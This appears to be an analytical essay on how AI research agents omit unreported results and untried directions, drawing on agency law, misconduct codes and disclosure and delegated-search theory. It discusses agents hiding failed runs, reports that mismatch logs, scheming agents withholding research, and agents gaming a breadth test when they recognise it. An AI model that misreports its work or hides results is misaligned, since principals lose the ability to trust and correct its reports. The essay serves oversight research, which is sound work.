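# Unexplored directions and unreported findings in research done by AI

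## What an AI researcher can leave out, and when that breaks an instruction

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans studies, runs experiments and writes up the results with little human help. Its principal is the person or organisation it works for and whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Both terms come from the law of agency. The *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (American Law Institute, 2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. Software does not currently qualify as an agent in that legal sense, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses the legal terms only as an analytical framework. They are useful because delegating to software creates the same problem as delegating to a person: the agent has information that the principal lacks.

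A research agent can fail its principal by leaving something out of its report, even if every sentence in the report is true.

Suppose a company gives a research agent a list of twelve training methods and asks which most reduces the deception rate of the company's language model, meaning the share of test conversations in which the model misleads the user. The agent tests five methods, reports on two and recommends the better one. It never considers a thirteenth method, absent from the list, that would have beaten the other twelve. The search space, the set of hypotheses, methods and designs that someone could reasonably try on the question, includes at least these thirteen methods, but the company receives results for only two.

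Suppose the untreated model deceives in 20% of conversations, and the two reported methods lower that to 12% and 14%. The agent also tested three methods that it didn't report. Two of them left the rate unchanged, and one raised it to 26%.

### What each omission leaves behind

The three missing results are unreported findings, because the agent obtained them but left them out of its report. They should still appear in the run log, the machine record of the agent's actions, code, experiments and outputs. If the log shows five training jobs and the report only two, anyone with both documents can find the discrepancy. Such discrepancies seem to be common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a diagnostic study of eight models on 100 research tasks, lists 484 cases where the report and the log don't match, with 46 to 77 per model. That figure can also include cases where an agent claimed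 work it never did, so it doesn't measure omissions alone.

The agent never ran seven of the methods on the list. Suppose its recorded reasoning, the text it generates while working, contains a line dismissing them as too expensive. The seven methods are then discarded ideas, meaning that the agent considered them and dropped them without telling the company. The evidence is weaker here, because an agent can drop an idea without writing anything down. Its stated reasons may also be unreliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by research agents, cites earlier work showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer. The line about expense is therefore decent evidence that the agent considered the seven methods, but poor evidence of why it dropped them.

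The thirteenth method is an untried direction, a promising line of work that the agent never raised or tested. No job, file or sentence records it, so there is no artifact to audit and the omission cannot be caught. Strictly speaking, this is true only of untried directions, though people often say it of all omissions.

The log contains no training job for the thirteenth method, but it contains none for the seven untested methods either. The company can spot those seven at a glance because it wrote the list that includes them. The thirteenth is harder to spot because the company has no reference set for it, meaning an independent list of what the agent could have tried or reported.

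### Why omission needs a standard

All research leaves most possible experiments untried and most details unreported. The agent in the example also did not report its file names, and there were hundreds of slightly different learning rates it did not try, but nobody would complain about either. A gap counts as an omission only if the instruction required what is missing, or if having it would have changed the principal's decision.

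Under agency law, an agent who seeks the principal's consent to something otherwise disloyal must disclose the facts that, in the words of the American Law Institute, "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment", unless the principal already knows them or does not wish to know them. The rule covers a narrow situation, but its test of whether a fact would change the principal's decision is useful in others.

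The three unreported results reveal that one method makes the model more deceptive, which the company would presumably like to know before another team tries it. They do not change which tested method came out best, since 12% is still the lowest rate, but they do change how far the company should trust that number. In the simplest case, the methods do not differ and each measured rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The lower of two measurements will then fall on average about 0.56 standard errors, or 1.7 points, below the true rate, and the lowest of five will fall about 1.16 standard errors, or 3.5 points, below it. A reader who believes that the agent tested only two methods will therefore correct for only about half of this error.

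*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem among developers of these systems. A developer can submit many AI-generated papers for blind review, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. The acceptances are real, but outsiders can learn little from them about how reliably the system does good research.

### Three instructions, from checkable to hopeless

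A principal can try to deal with all this by giving better instructions, and some instructions are far easier to check than others.

"Report every run" is the easiest instruction to check, because the principal can compare the log with the report and look for jobs that appear in only one of them. The principal should decide beforehand whether a crashed job, a two-minute pilot, or a repeat with a different random seed counts as a run. The log must also be complete, and the agent must not be able to alter it. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) requires similar care in investigations of human misconduct. Its 2024 rule on research misconduct tells institutions to secure the research record, where possible, before or when they notify the accused. But the instruction covers only what the agent ran. An agent that tested two methods and reported both would comply, even though the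 company would know less than if the agent had tested and reported five.

"Explore broadly" covers more and is much harder to check, because it doesn't specify whether testing five methods out of twelve is enough. Under the agency law provision quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent should adopt the meaning it knows the principal has in mind or, failing that, the meaning a reasonable person in its position would adopt in context. Five methods is broad if the company's own researchers usually compare three, but not if they usually run all twelve. Either way, the agent's work can't be judged without some view of what competent researchers would have tried. The principal can replace the phrase with a countable rule ("test all twelve", "spend a day looking for alternatives"), which is easier to check but covers only what the principal already thought of.

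The instruction "Tell me anything I would want to know" covers everything that matters, but compliance is almost impossible to check. Human agents already have a version of this duty. As Kolt notes, the Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows, or should know, when it knows that the principal "would wish to have" them. A court can ask what a competent broker or lawyer would have known. For an AI system, Kolt writes, it is unclear how to determine what the agent "knows" or "should know", and finding out what knowledge a model retains is an open scientific question. The instruction also leaves the agent to decide what is important. If it passes on three facts out of three thousand, a principal who wants to check that choice has to read the other 2,997, which is the work the principal delegated.

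Noncompliance by omission can be defined as failing to try or report something that an instruction calls for, as a reasonable agent in the same position would read it, without telling the principal. An agent that tests only five methods and says so may have disobeyed the instruction, but it falls outside this definition because it has not hidden the omission.

By this definition, the company has a complaint even if it gave no special instruction. Nobody can determine which of twelve methods works best from results on two, so answering the question required comparing all twelve or saying plainly that the comparison was incomplete. Missing the thirteenth method may have been the most harmful omission, but the company asked only about twelve, so it broke no instruction unless the company had also said something like "explore broadly".

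### Three causes that look alike

If a person tested five methods, reported two and missed the best one, observers would usually suspect self-interest. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests, and observes that they often fail to serve their users' interests anyway. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) offers a more useful breakdown of the causes. Discussing research on making AI systems safe, it distinguishes systems that cannot do the work from systems that could but do not, either because their developers failed to draw out the ability or because the systems are scheming.

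Lack of ability is the most mundane explanation for an unexplored direction and should probably be considered first. The agent may not know enough to think of another method. It may also lose track of its budget or its instructions. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents ignored explicit rules on how long to spend exploring, and attributed this to "instruction drift".

Habits formed in training can be a subtler cause of omissions. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on human approval makes research look correct to human judges, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They do not single out omissions, but omissions fit the description because a missing row in a table is harder to notice than a wrong number. An agent trained on such reviews could learn to write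 tidy reports about successful methods without planning to mislead anyone. Habits can also limit what an agent explores. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for research agents, describes agents as often over-conforming to human guidance and persisting in unproductive directions. If that guidance is a list of twelve methods, an over-conforming agent would have no reason to try others.

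An agent can also leave something out intentionally. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and Carlsmith says a schemer could deliberately withhold research that it is able to do. In the example, a scheming agent would leave out the thirteenth method because it recognised that the method removes a disposition it wants to keep.

In all of these cases the company receives the same document with the same two results. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, and points out that people often have good evidence that their human colleagues are trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get for AI systems, but the company could get some by giving a fresh copy of the agent the bare question, without the list, and seeing which methods it proposes. If the copy proposes the thirteenth,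 inability looks like a worse explanation for the omission. Separating habit from intent is harder, because it depends on whether the agent tends to leave things out when it stands to gain from doing so, and one case can't establish a pattern.

### Does an unintended omission break the instruction?

*The European Code of Conduct for Research Integrity* (2023), published for human researchers by ALLEA, the federation of European academies, counts "omitting, or suppressing data or results without justification" as falsification. It separately lists withholding results without justification as an unacceptable practice. Neither passage mentions the researcher's state of mind. The omission seems deliberate, since other entries in the same list do mention it, such as those condemning "deliberately using" journals that undermine research quality and accusing a colleague "in a malicious way".

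By contrast, the American definition of falsification excludes genuine mistakes, though it also covers omitted results, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Institutions must ask whether the conduct was intentional, knowing or reckless, and when they report on an inquiry, HHS requires them to note any potential evidence of honest error. Recklessness means "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*.

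Three arguments support judging research agents by their conduct rather than their intent. First, the omission leads the company to adopt the wrong method, or to trust the 12% too much, whatever the agent intended. Second, the company can observe conduct, but it has to infer intent from a system whose stated reasons may not be its real ones. Third, a test of intent would excuse the omissions that training is likely to produce. Under that test, an agent that left unfavourable results out of every report purely from habit would never have disobeyed.

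Defenders of the intent test can reply that the cause determines what the principal should do next. If the agent lacked the ability, the principal can give it a smaller task or use a better model, and if it has a bad habit, it needs different training. If it hid the results on purpose, the company has reason to doubt everything else it produced, including the two results it did report. They can also argue that the test is fairer, and this argument applies to machines better than one might expect. If researchers were judged only by what they failed to try, all of them would be at fault, since somebody will eventually find a better method.

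These arguments mostly answer different questions. Whether the agent complied depends on the instruction and what the agent did, and the conduct test works well for this when the instruction is "report every run". What to do about a failure depends on its cause. These questions are harder to separate when the instruction is vaguer. "Tell me anything I would want to know" cannot require an agent to report what it had no way of knowing, so whether it complied depends partly on what it knew. It doesn't have to intend harm to break that instruction, though, and an agent that had the 26% result and left it out has broken it.

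Little in either code applies to the thirteenth method. The closest provision is ALLEA's requirement that researchers take account of the state of the art when they develop ideas. Misconduct rules developed in response to people suppressing data they had, and they don't cover a failure to think of an idea.

### When the agent is the better researcher

So far the company has had the advantage of being able to list twelve methods. It could use the list to notice that seven never ran, and its own researchers could judge whether five was a broad search. Both checks depend on the principal knowing the field about as well as the agent does.

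Bowkis and colleagues expect humans to direct less of the research as automation proceeds. Early on, humans set the targets and the research directions. Later, agents propose the directions and even the ways of measuring success, and human researchers come to resemble a funding body that evaluates the outputs of a grant. The paper counts steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers in that position can find errors in the work they receive, but to notice a missing direction they would have to know which directions were possible.

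Carlsmith is more hopeful, at least about research that experiments can test and about agents roughly as capable as top human experts. He thinks people can evaluate such agents' work much more easily than that of a vastly superior system. He is partly right, since if a rival laboratory tries the thirteenth method, the result will show the company what it missed. But this correction depends on somebody else having the idea, and it comes too late for any decision the company has already made.

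The legal standard becomes harder to enforce as agents become more capable. What an agent "should know" grows with its skill, so a more capable agent owes its principal more information. But the principal knows less of the field by comparison, and is less able to show that the agent failed to provide that information. Today the company could hire an outside expert to say that any competent researcher would have raised the thirteenth method. That will no longer be possible once the agent is better than every available expert.

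## Theory of disclosure: what a reader can infer from silence

The company in the example asked about twelve training methods and received results for two. It can still learn something from the silence about the other ten, but how much it can learn depends on what it believes the agent knows. Economists have studied this kind of inference since around 1980, usually by considering a buyer who doesn't know the quality of a product and a seller who does, and who can withhold that information but can't lie about it.

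Under certain conditions, a seller will disclose everything, including bad news, even though no rule requires it. If those conditions held for research agents, a principal would only have to stop its agent from making false statements, and the agent would have no reason to hide results.

### Why readers treat silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with boxes that hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and that any label must be true. If a box has no label, a buyer can conclude that it is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. A box labeled "at least six" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven."

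The same argument works for a research result. Suppose the result has a value between 0 and 1, where a higher value makes the agent's work look better, and the reader initially considers every value equally likely. The agent wants the reader's estimate to be as high as possible. If agents never disclosed anything, the reader would estimate 0.5, so every agent with a result above 0.5 would prefer to disclose it. Once they all do so, only results below 0.5 stay hidden, and the reader lowers the estimate for a silent agent to 0.25. Agents with results between 0.25 and 0.5 now do better by disclosing, which lowers the estimate to 0.125, and so on.

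If agents hide every result below some threshold t, the reader's estimate for a silent agent is t/2. An agent with a result just under t would then gain by disclosing it, so the threshold falls until it reaches zero. Economists call this process unravelling.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a more general version, in which a salesman has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Because the salesman can always disclose everything, the buyer's estimate of the product's quality is never lower than the full data would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. The salesman therefore can't gain anything by hiding data.

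Both proofs need strong assumptions. Grossman considers only facts that an outsider can check at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world wouldn't qualify, because nobody can say precisely what would make it true. Milgrom acknowledges that his model also lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is an extreme assumption.

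Even a small cost of disclosure stops the unravelling. Smith's notes for a Stanford course, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the condition t − c = the average of all results below t, where c is the cost and t is the disclosure threshold. In the example above, that average is t/2, so t = 2c, and a cost of 0.1 leaves the worst fifth of results undisclosed. For a research agent, c might represent the space a result takes up in a report that the principal wants to keep short.

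Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. This works only if the buyer knows how many items there are. The company doesn't know that its agent tested five methods. If it did, it could infer from the reported deception rates of 12% and 14% that the other three rates were probably 14% or higher (they were 20%, 20% and 26%).

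### When there may be nothing to report

Sometimes a sender is silent because it has no evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. In the model, investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, and a manager with no news can't prove that.

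The threshold is easy to derive when values are uniform between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the agent has a result. Agents with results above t disclose them. The silent ones are those without a result, who make up 1 − p of all agents and whose methods have an average value of 1/2, and those hiding a result, who make up p × t and whose results have an average value of t/2. The reader's estimate for a silent agent is the weighted average:

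[(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

An agent exactly at the threshold must gain nothing by switching between disclosure and silence, so this estimate must equal t. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

The agent hides every result below t. It stays silent with probability √(1 − p), so a reader can calculate how often a silent agent is hiding something.

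| Probability that the agent has a result (p) | Agent hides results below | Probability of silence | Share of silent agents hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p is 0.5, an agent can hide a fairly mediocre result, because most silent agents have no result to hide and the reader therefore judges silence leniently. When p is 0.99, silence is rare and looks bad, so only the very worst results are worth hiding. As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and the model becomes Grossman's.

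This describes the company's position quite well. The company knows all twelve methods, but for each of the ten missing results it can't tell whether the agent never ran the method or ran it and didn't report the result. If the company thinks both are equally likely, the agent can safely hide any result below 0.41. A complete run log would remove this uncertainty by showing that the agent ran three of the ten methods. For those three, p becomes 1, and the company can assume the worst about any result the agent still won't disclose.

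The company can therefore make a result harder to hide without seeing it, as long as it knows the result exists. Clinical trial registries do this for research done by people by announcing a trial before anyone knows its outcome.

Checking the log only occasionally also reduces withholding. Suppose p is 0.5 and the company looks at the log half the time, learning whether a result exists but not what it is. If an agent at the threshold stays silent, there is now an even chance that the company knows it is hiding a result and so estimates its value at t/2. This lowers the threshold from 0.41 to 0.28. If the company checks 90% of the time, the threshold falls to about 0.08. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, obtains a similar result for a firm sold at auction, in which the threshold below which the firm withholds information falls as investors become more likely to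 know whether it has any.

### When the reader does not know how many trials there were

So far each method has had at most one result. But a research agent can repeat an experiment, change a setting and try again, or test many variants and report the best.

Unreported repeat testing can badly mislead readers even when no one is strategically choosing what to disclose. Suppose an agent tests 20 methods that have no effect, and counts a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the method has no effect. Each test therefore has a 95% chance of correctly giving a non-significant result. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 do so is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the agent has about a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result.

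With 20 tests, the best result will also overstate the method's effect more than it did with five. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of 20 runs of pure noise will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean. Suppose 20 useless methods all leave the deception rate at 20%, and the standard error is 3 percentage points, as before. The lowest measured rate will then average about 14.4%, which is almost as good as the 14% the agent reported for its second method.

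A reader who knows that an agent ran 20 tests can correct for them by requiring a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05, which brings the chance of at least one false positive back to about 5%. But an agent that reports only its best run leaves out the number of tests.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studies a biased researcher whose effort the reader can't observe. In Henry's model, the researcher does strictly worse than when the reader can see the effort, because the reader can work out how much research would have been worth doing and treats any shortfall in the report as hidden bad news. The researcher therefore has to do more research than it otherwise would, and discloses all of it. The extra research can benefit society, in which case a rule requiring disclosure can make things worse. In other cases the researcher withholds evidence, and such a rule becomes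 more attractive.

*Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) points out that Henry's result depends on the researcher fixing the amount of research in advance. In the paper's model, the researcher looks at each result before deciding whether to run another test, so the number of tests depends on luck and the reader can't work it out. The researcher can't invent results or prove that it didn't run a particular test, but it can hide failures.

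In one of their examples, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each test gives the right answer seven times out of eight. If the reader knows that the researcher ran only one test, a favourable result raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 87.5%. But if persuading the reader is worth about five to seven times the cost of a test, the researcher will try again after one failure. A favourable result then raises the probability to only about 81%, because the reader has to allow for a hidden failure. Extending the calculation to more attempts gives about 67% for a researcher who would make up to five, and 52% for one who would make up to 20.

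Felgenhauer and Schulte show that when tests are free, no number of favourable results can persuade a rational reader. The researcher can keep testing until it has as many as the reader demands, whether or not the claim is true.

If tests take time or money, the reader can demand more evidence. In the same example, two favourable results raise the probability that the claim is true to about 95%. This works because a researcher whose first test fails expects to need too many more tests and gives up, so someone who gets two favourable results was probably testing a true claim.

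The same evidence should persuade a reader less if it comes from someone who has more to gain from persuading them or who can run tests more cheaply. Felgenhauer and Schulte suggest that falling research costs may force authors to include more robustness checks, and note that appendices in the journal *Econometrica* grew from roughly 6% of a paper in 1985 to 21% in 2009. They also show that if a report can include only a limited number of results, cheap enough tests can make persuasion impossible.

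This should worry anyone who reads reports by research agents, although Felgenhauer and Schulte do not discuss AI. A research agent can often run another variant for a small fraction of what it would cost a person. Tests that involve training large models are still expensive, and agents usually have budgets, so their evidence has some value. But three favourable runs from an agent that could have run a thousand are much weaker evidence than three from a graduate student who could have run only four. The budget also gives the principal some protection, because a company that pays for computing time can see from the bill whether its agent ran five training jobs or fifty. Felgenhauer and Schulte exclude from their model any such clue about how long the research took.

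### When scrutiny changes the research

Some of the theory suggests that the principal should not always watch every trial, because a strategic researcher who knows they are being watched may run different experiments.

Herresthal (2020) compares hidden testing with observable testing. When the reader can see each test, the researcher may stop early even though further tests could benefit both of them, because a favourable early result is enough to get the decision the researcher wants and another test might undo it. Under some conditions, the reader is therefore better off when testing is hidden. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, also let the researcher design each experiment. They find that private experimentation persuades the reader less often than public experimentation but gives the reader better information.

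These results depend on the researcher responding to scepticism with stronger evidence. An agent that leaves out failed runs from habit will not do that, so hiding its trials only deprives the principal of information. The results also don't show that a principal should avoid looking at the log after the research is over, unless the agent expects the principal to look and changes its behaviour.

*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) describes a subtler problem, in which the researcher reports everything it learned but chose to learn less. In the main example, a claim has a 25% chance of being true. The researcher can prove to the reader that the claim is at least 50% likely, but can't prove anything stronger, and would gain most if the reader became 80% confident. If the reader could see which test the researcher chose, the researcher would use one that either refutes the claim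 or makes it 80% likely.

This no longer works if the researcher chooses the test in secret. Suppose the reader took the proof to mean that the claim is 80% likely to be true. The researcher could then switch to a laxer test that produces the same proof more often but makes the claim only 50% likely. The reader expects this and takes the proof to mean 50%, so the researcher uses the laxer test. The reader ends up knowing everything the researcher knows, but both know less than they would if the reader could see which test was chosen.

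Escudé assumes that what the researcher can prove depends on its overall belief, so it can't cherry-pick individual results as it could in Felgenhauer and Schulte's model. Although this helps the reader, full disclosure still doesn't guarantee good research. A principal who wants to know whether an agent used a weak test has to look at the experiment's design as well as its results.

### How well research agents fit the theory

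The theory assumes a strategic sender who discloses a mediocre result because silence would make the reader assume something worse. Research agents may not reason this way. Suppose an agent tests five methods, runs out of room in its report and drops three at random. The missing results are then no worse on average than the reported ones, and a reader who assumes the worst will be too pessimistic.

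An agent that has learned in training to write tidy, successful reports is more likely to omit bad results than good ones. A reader is therefore right to be suspicious of silence and can lower its estimate. But suspicion won't make the agent disclose more, so the unravelling that would have brought the results into the open never starts.

Training could conceivably supply the missing incentive to disclose. If the people who grade an agent's reports assumed that each missing result was the worst possible, the agent might learn to disclose everything without thinking about what a reader would infer. But the graders would need the log, or something like it, to know which results were missing. If they saw only the report, they might reward the agents that hid their failures best.

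Human senders don't fit the theory perfectly either. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than models of this kind can explain. Possible reasons include fear of lawsuits and a wish to build a reputation for candour. Grossman deliberately excluded long-term relationships, where reputation matters, to make the case for hiding information as strong as possible. Developers of research agents have reputations to protect, but it's unclear how much that affects what an agent writes in a given report.

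The assumption of verifiable evidence fits research agents rather better. An agent's experiments consist of code and files, so the principal can often rerun them, which is rarely as easy with a human laboratory's experiments. But the agent can still make false claims, and the mismatches in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggest that readers can't assume a report is honest. Unravelling doesn't work if the principal never checks the agent's claims. Someone with a complete log that the agent can't alter can come close to verifying the claim "I have reported every run", which is most of what Milgrom's extreme assumption requires.

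A reader can't use the log to verify the claim "I have reported every idea I considered", because discarded ideas may leave no trace in it. For those ideas, the reader is still in the situation Dye describes, unable to tell whether an agent has nothing to report or is withholding something.

The theory also assumes that the reader knows what could exist. A buyer can interpret an unlabelled box because he can see it and knows it holds up to 100 apples. Likewise, the company can interpret a missing result for any method on its list. Hidden repeats and variants are much harder to interpret, because the list doesn't show how many times the agent tried each method.

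### Ideas the agent never had

Readers' scepticism can't uncover a method the agent never thought of, because it can only make the agent disclose what it already has.

The company reading the report doesn't notice an omission either, because it never thought of the thirteenth method and so didn't expect the report to cover it. Even if an outside expert mentioned the method later, the company would learn nothing about the method's quality from its omission. In Dye's model, when the agent has no result, the best estimate of the value is the average the reader would have assumed beforehand.

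An agent might also know of the thirteenth method and deliberately not test it. Models of private experimentation cover a researcher who decides that a test isn't worth running, so a reader who knew about the method could ask why the agent had avoided it. If the reader doesn't know about the method, an agent that expects the company to inspect every run can avoid an unwelcome finding by never running the experiment, and its report would still match a complete log.

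## Theory of delegated search: what is lost when options are never examined

The company can't ask about a method it has never thought of, but it can decide in advance what it will accept. Suppose it had told the agent that it would adopt only a method that brought the deception rate below 10%. The agent's best result, 12%, would have failed, so an agent that wanted the company to adopt its proposal would have had a reason to keep looking.

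Economists have studied delegated choice since the 1970s. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes an agent who picks one project for a principal from a set that only the agent can see. The principal can check only the features of the chosen project. In the basic version, the principal can't pay the agent more for a better choice, so it can only decide in advance which projects to allow.

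### Why a principal should refuse some good proposals

The idea came from merger policy, as Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in an earlier draft. A firm may have several possible mergers, and it will propose the most profitable one that the regulator allows. Suppose merger A would earn the firm 10 and cost consumers 4, for a total gain of 6. Merger B would earn the firm 5 and benefit consumers by 4, for a total of 9. A regulator that allows any merger with a positive total will get A. If it allows only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm has to propose B, and the total rises by 3. But if A is the only merger available, the stricter rule blocks it, and the total is 6 lower. The stricter rule therefore gives a higher total on average only if B is available more than two-thirds of the time.

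Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should always forbid some projects that it would benefit from. The principal loses almost nothing by refusing a project that is barely worth having, and the agent may then pick one that is worth much more. Under fairly general conditions, the principal should also allow a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

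If the agent has to work to find projects, a strict rule can backfire by reducing what the agent gains from searching. In that version of the model, the principal may do better by allowing some projects that harm it, so that the agent keeps looking. For a research agent, the closest equivalent to that gain is probably the reward it receives in training. If developers reward only proposals that succeed, agents may learn to stick to safe ones, although the model wasn't designed for software and doesn't show that this happens.

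### How much a threshold guarantees

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much a principal loses by delegating a search to an agent instead of doing it itself. In their main model, the agent examines n options, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The principal sees what the proposal is worth to it and accepts anything above a threshold. With the right threshold, the principal gets on average at least half the value of the best of the n options. This holds whatever the agent wants, as long as it would rather have a proposal accepted than have none accepted.

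The proof sets the threshold t at the median value of the best option, so that at least one option reaches it in half of all searches. The best option can't be worth more than t plus the sum of the amounts by which the options exceed t. The principal therefore needs to collect half of t and half of that sum.

The principal gets half of t on average because at least one option clears the threshold half the time. It also gets the full excess over t whenever exactly one option clears, since the agent must then propose that option even if the agent dislikes it. For any given option, the chance that no other option clears is at least one half, so the principal gets, on average, at least half of each option's expected excess.

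Kleinberg and Kleinberg took this argument from the problem of a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take each one or lose it. A gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold can expect at least half as much as someone who sees all the prizes in advance. In delegated search, the agent's preferences determine which acceptable option the principal gets, just as the order of the prizes does for the gambler.

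If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the principal's, the guarantee rises from half to about 63%. The principal needs to know n, but not the agent's preferences. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how much effort the agent put into the search matters more than knowing how much the agent gains from its proposal.

They also consider a public list of options, where both sides know what each option would be worth if it worked and the agent bears a cost to find out whether it does. This is closer to the company's list of twelve methods, though the company doesn't know how much each method would reduce deception. The principal can again secure at least half of what it could get if it did the search itself, after subtracting the cost of the search. If the agent can check only part of the list, the guarantee they prove falls to about 32%.

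### An agent that examines three options instead of ten

Suppose there are ten options, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and the company gets nothing if it rejects the agent's proposal. If the company examined all ten itself, the best would be worth 10/11, or 0.909, on average. If it instead accepted whatever the agent proposed, an agent with exactly opposite preferences would propose the worst option, worth 0.091 on average.

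With a threshold t, the chance that all ten options fall short is t to the power of 10. Every accepted proposal is worth at least t, so the company gets on average at least

t × (1 − t¹⁰)

If t is the median of the best option, 0.933, the guarantee is 0.467, slightly over half of 0.909. A company that knows the distribution can instead set t to 0.787, which gives the largest possible guarantee, 0.787 × 0.909, or 0.715. The company will usually get more than this because most accepted proposals exceed the threshold. It gets about 0.81 on average if the agent's preferences are unrelated to its own, and about 0.78 even if they are exactly opposed.

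Now suppose that the agent secretly examines only three options. The table assumes that its preferences are unrelated to the company's.

| | Agent examines ten | Agent examines three |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that find nothing acceptable | 9% | 49% |
| Average value of an accepted proposal | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Average value per task, counting empty searches as zero | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Guaranteed average value per task | 0.715 | 0.404 |

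The company can't tell the two kinds of agent apart by the value of an accepted proposal, which averages 0.89 for both. Even if the agent always proposes the best option it found, the averages differ only slightly, at 0.93 and 0.90. If the company initially considers the two kinds equally likely, one accepted proposal lowers the probability that it has the three-option agent only from 50% to 36%.

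Over many tasks, the company can detect an agent that examines too few options by counting its empty searches. If the company investigates when five or more of 20 searches come back empty, it has about a 3% chance of wrongly suspecting an agent that examines ten options per search, and less than a 1% chance of missing one that examines three.

Small gaps are much harder to detect this way. An agent that always skips one option out of ten returns nothing 11.6% of the time instead of 9.1%, and the company would need more than a thousand tasks to detect that difference reliably. An agent that overlooks only the thirteenth method would be about as hard to detect.

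The test also doesn't catch an agent that stops as soon as it finds something acceptable. Such an agent examines only 4.3 options on average, but it fails to find an acceptable one exactly as often as an agent that examines all ten. The company still gets everything the threshold guaranteed, so it has little to complain about if it only wanted a good enough method, but the threshold gave the agent no reason to look for the best one.

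### When the company does not know what to expect

These calculations assume that the company knows how good the options are likely to be. Suppose it sets the threshold at 0.787, but the options actually range from 0 to 2. An agent that examines three will fail to find one above the threshold only 6% of the time, less often than the company expects from an agent that examines ten. If the options range only from 0 to 0.85, an agent that examines all ten will fail 46% of the time and look lazy. From the failure rate alone, the company can't tell whether the agent searched badly or the options were poor. This is a serious problem for research, which people usually commission because they don't know how good the answers will be.

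Searching without good information is hard even for someone who doesn't delegate. In the standard model, a searcher pays to open boxes that contain prizes, knows the odds for each box, and learns nothing about one box by opening another. Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, describe a harder version in which the prizes are related and the searcher has to learn the odds from past examples. To get close to the best strategy, the searcher may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of boxes. A good strategy that opens the boxes in a fixed order is much easier to learn. Research methods are often related in this way, since the failure of one method usually counts against its close variants.

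The company could try to learn the right threshold from experience, lowering it after several empty searches and raising it after several easy successes. But a patient agent could hold back good proposals until the threshold fell. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (2023), which studies a principal that sets a new threshold in each round, cites an earlier result about a similar problem in pricing. If a buyer cares about future rounds as much as the present one, the seller's average loss per round may not shrink to zero, however many rounds they play.

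In the models, the principal also has a description of everything the agent might find, but the company has no such description. The company could roughly estimate how many options remain unseen by comparing several independent searches, but it would still have to guess what those options are worth.

### Evaluating outputs and evaluating processes

A threshold applies only to what the agent hands over, but the company can learn something about how the agent works by counting its empty searches. This is Carlsmith's distinction between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. For example, someone can check whether a string theory textbook is accurate by examining the book, or by examining the professors who wrote it and how they worked. In practice, most evaluation combines the two.

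Evaluating the process matters more for omissions because a method that was left out doesn't appear in the output. Carlsmith treats process-focused evaluation as a problem of generalisation, in which people observe how an AI system behaves where they can check its work and predict how it will behave where they can't. The evidence can come from tests of the system's behaviour or from tools that show what is happening inside it.

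The company could test for breadth by giving the agent problems for which researchers have already found the promising methods, and counting how many of those methods it proposes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the agent's training data ends, so that it can't just remember the answers. A good score would be encouraging, but it might not carry over to a field where nobody knows the answers yet. A scheming agent might also recognise the test and search more widely than usual.

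### Why breadth is hard to judge

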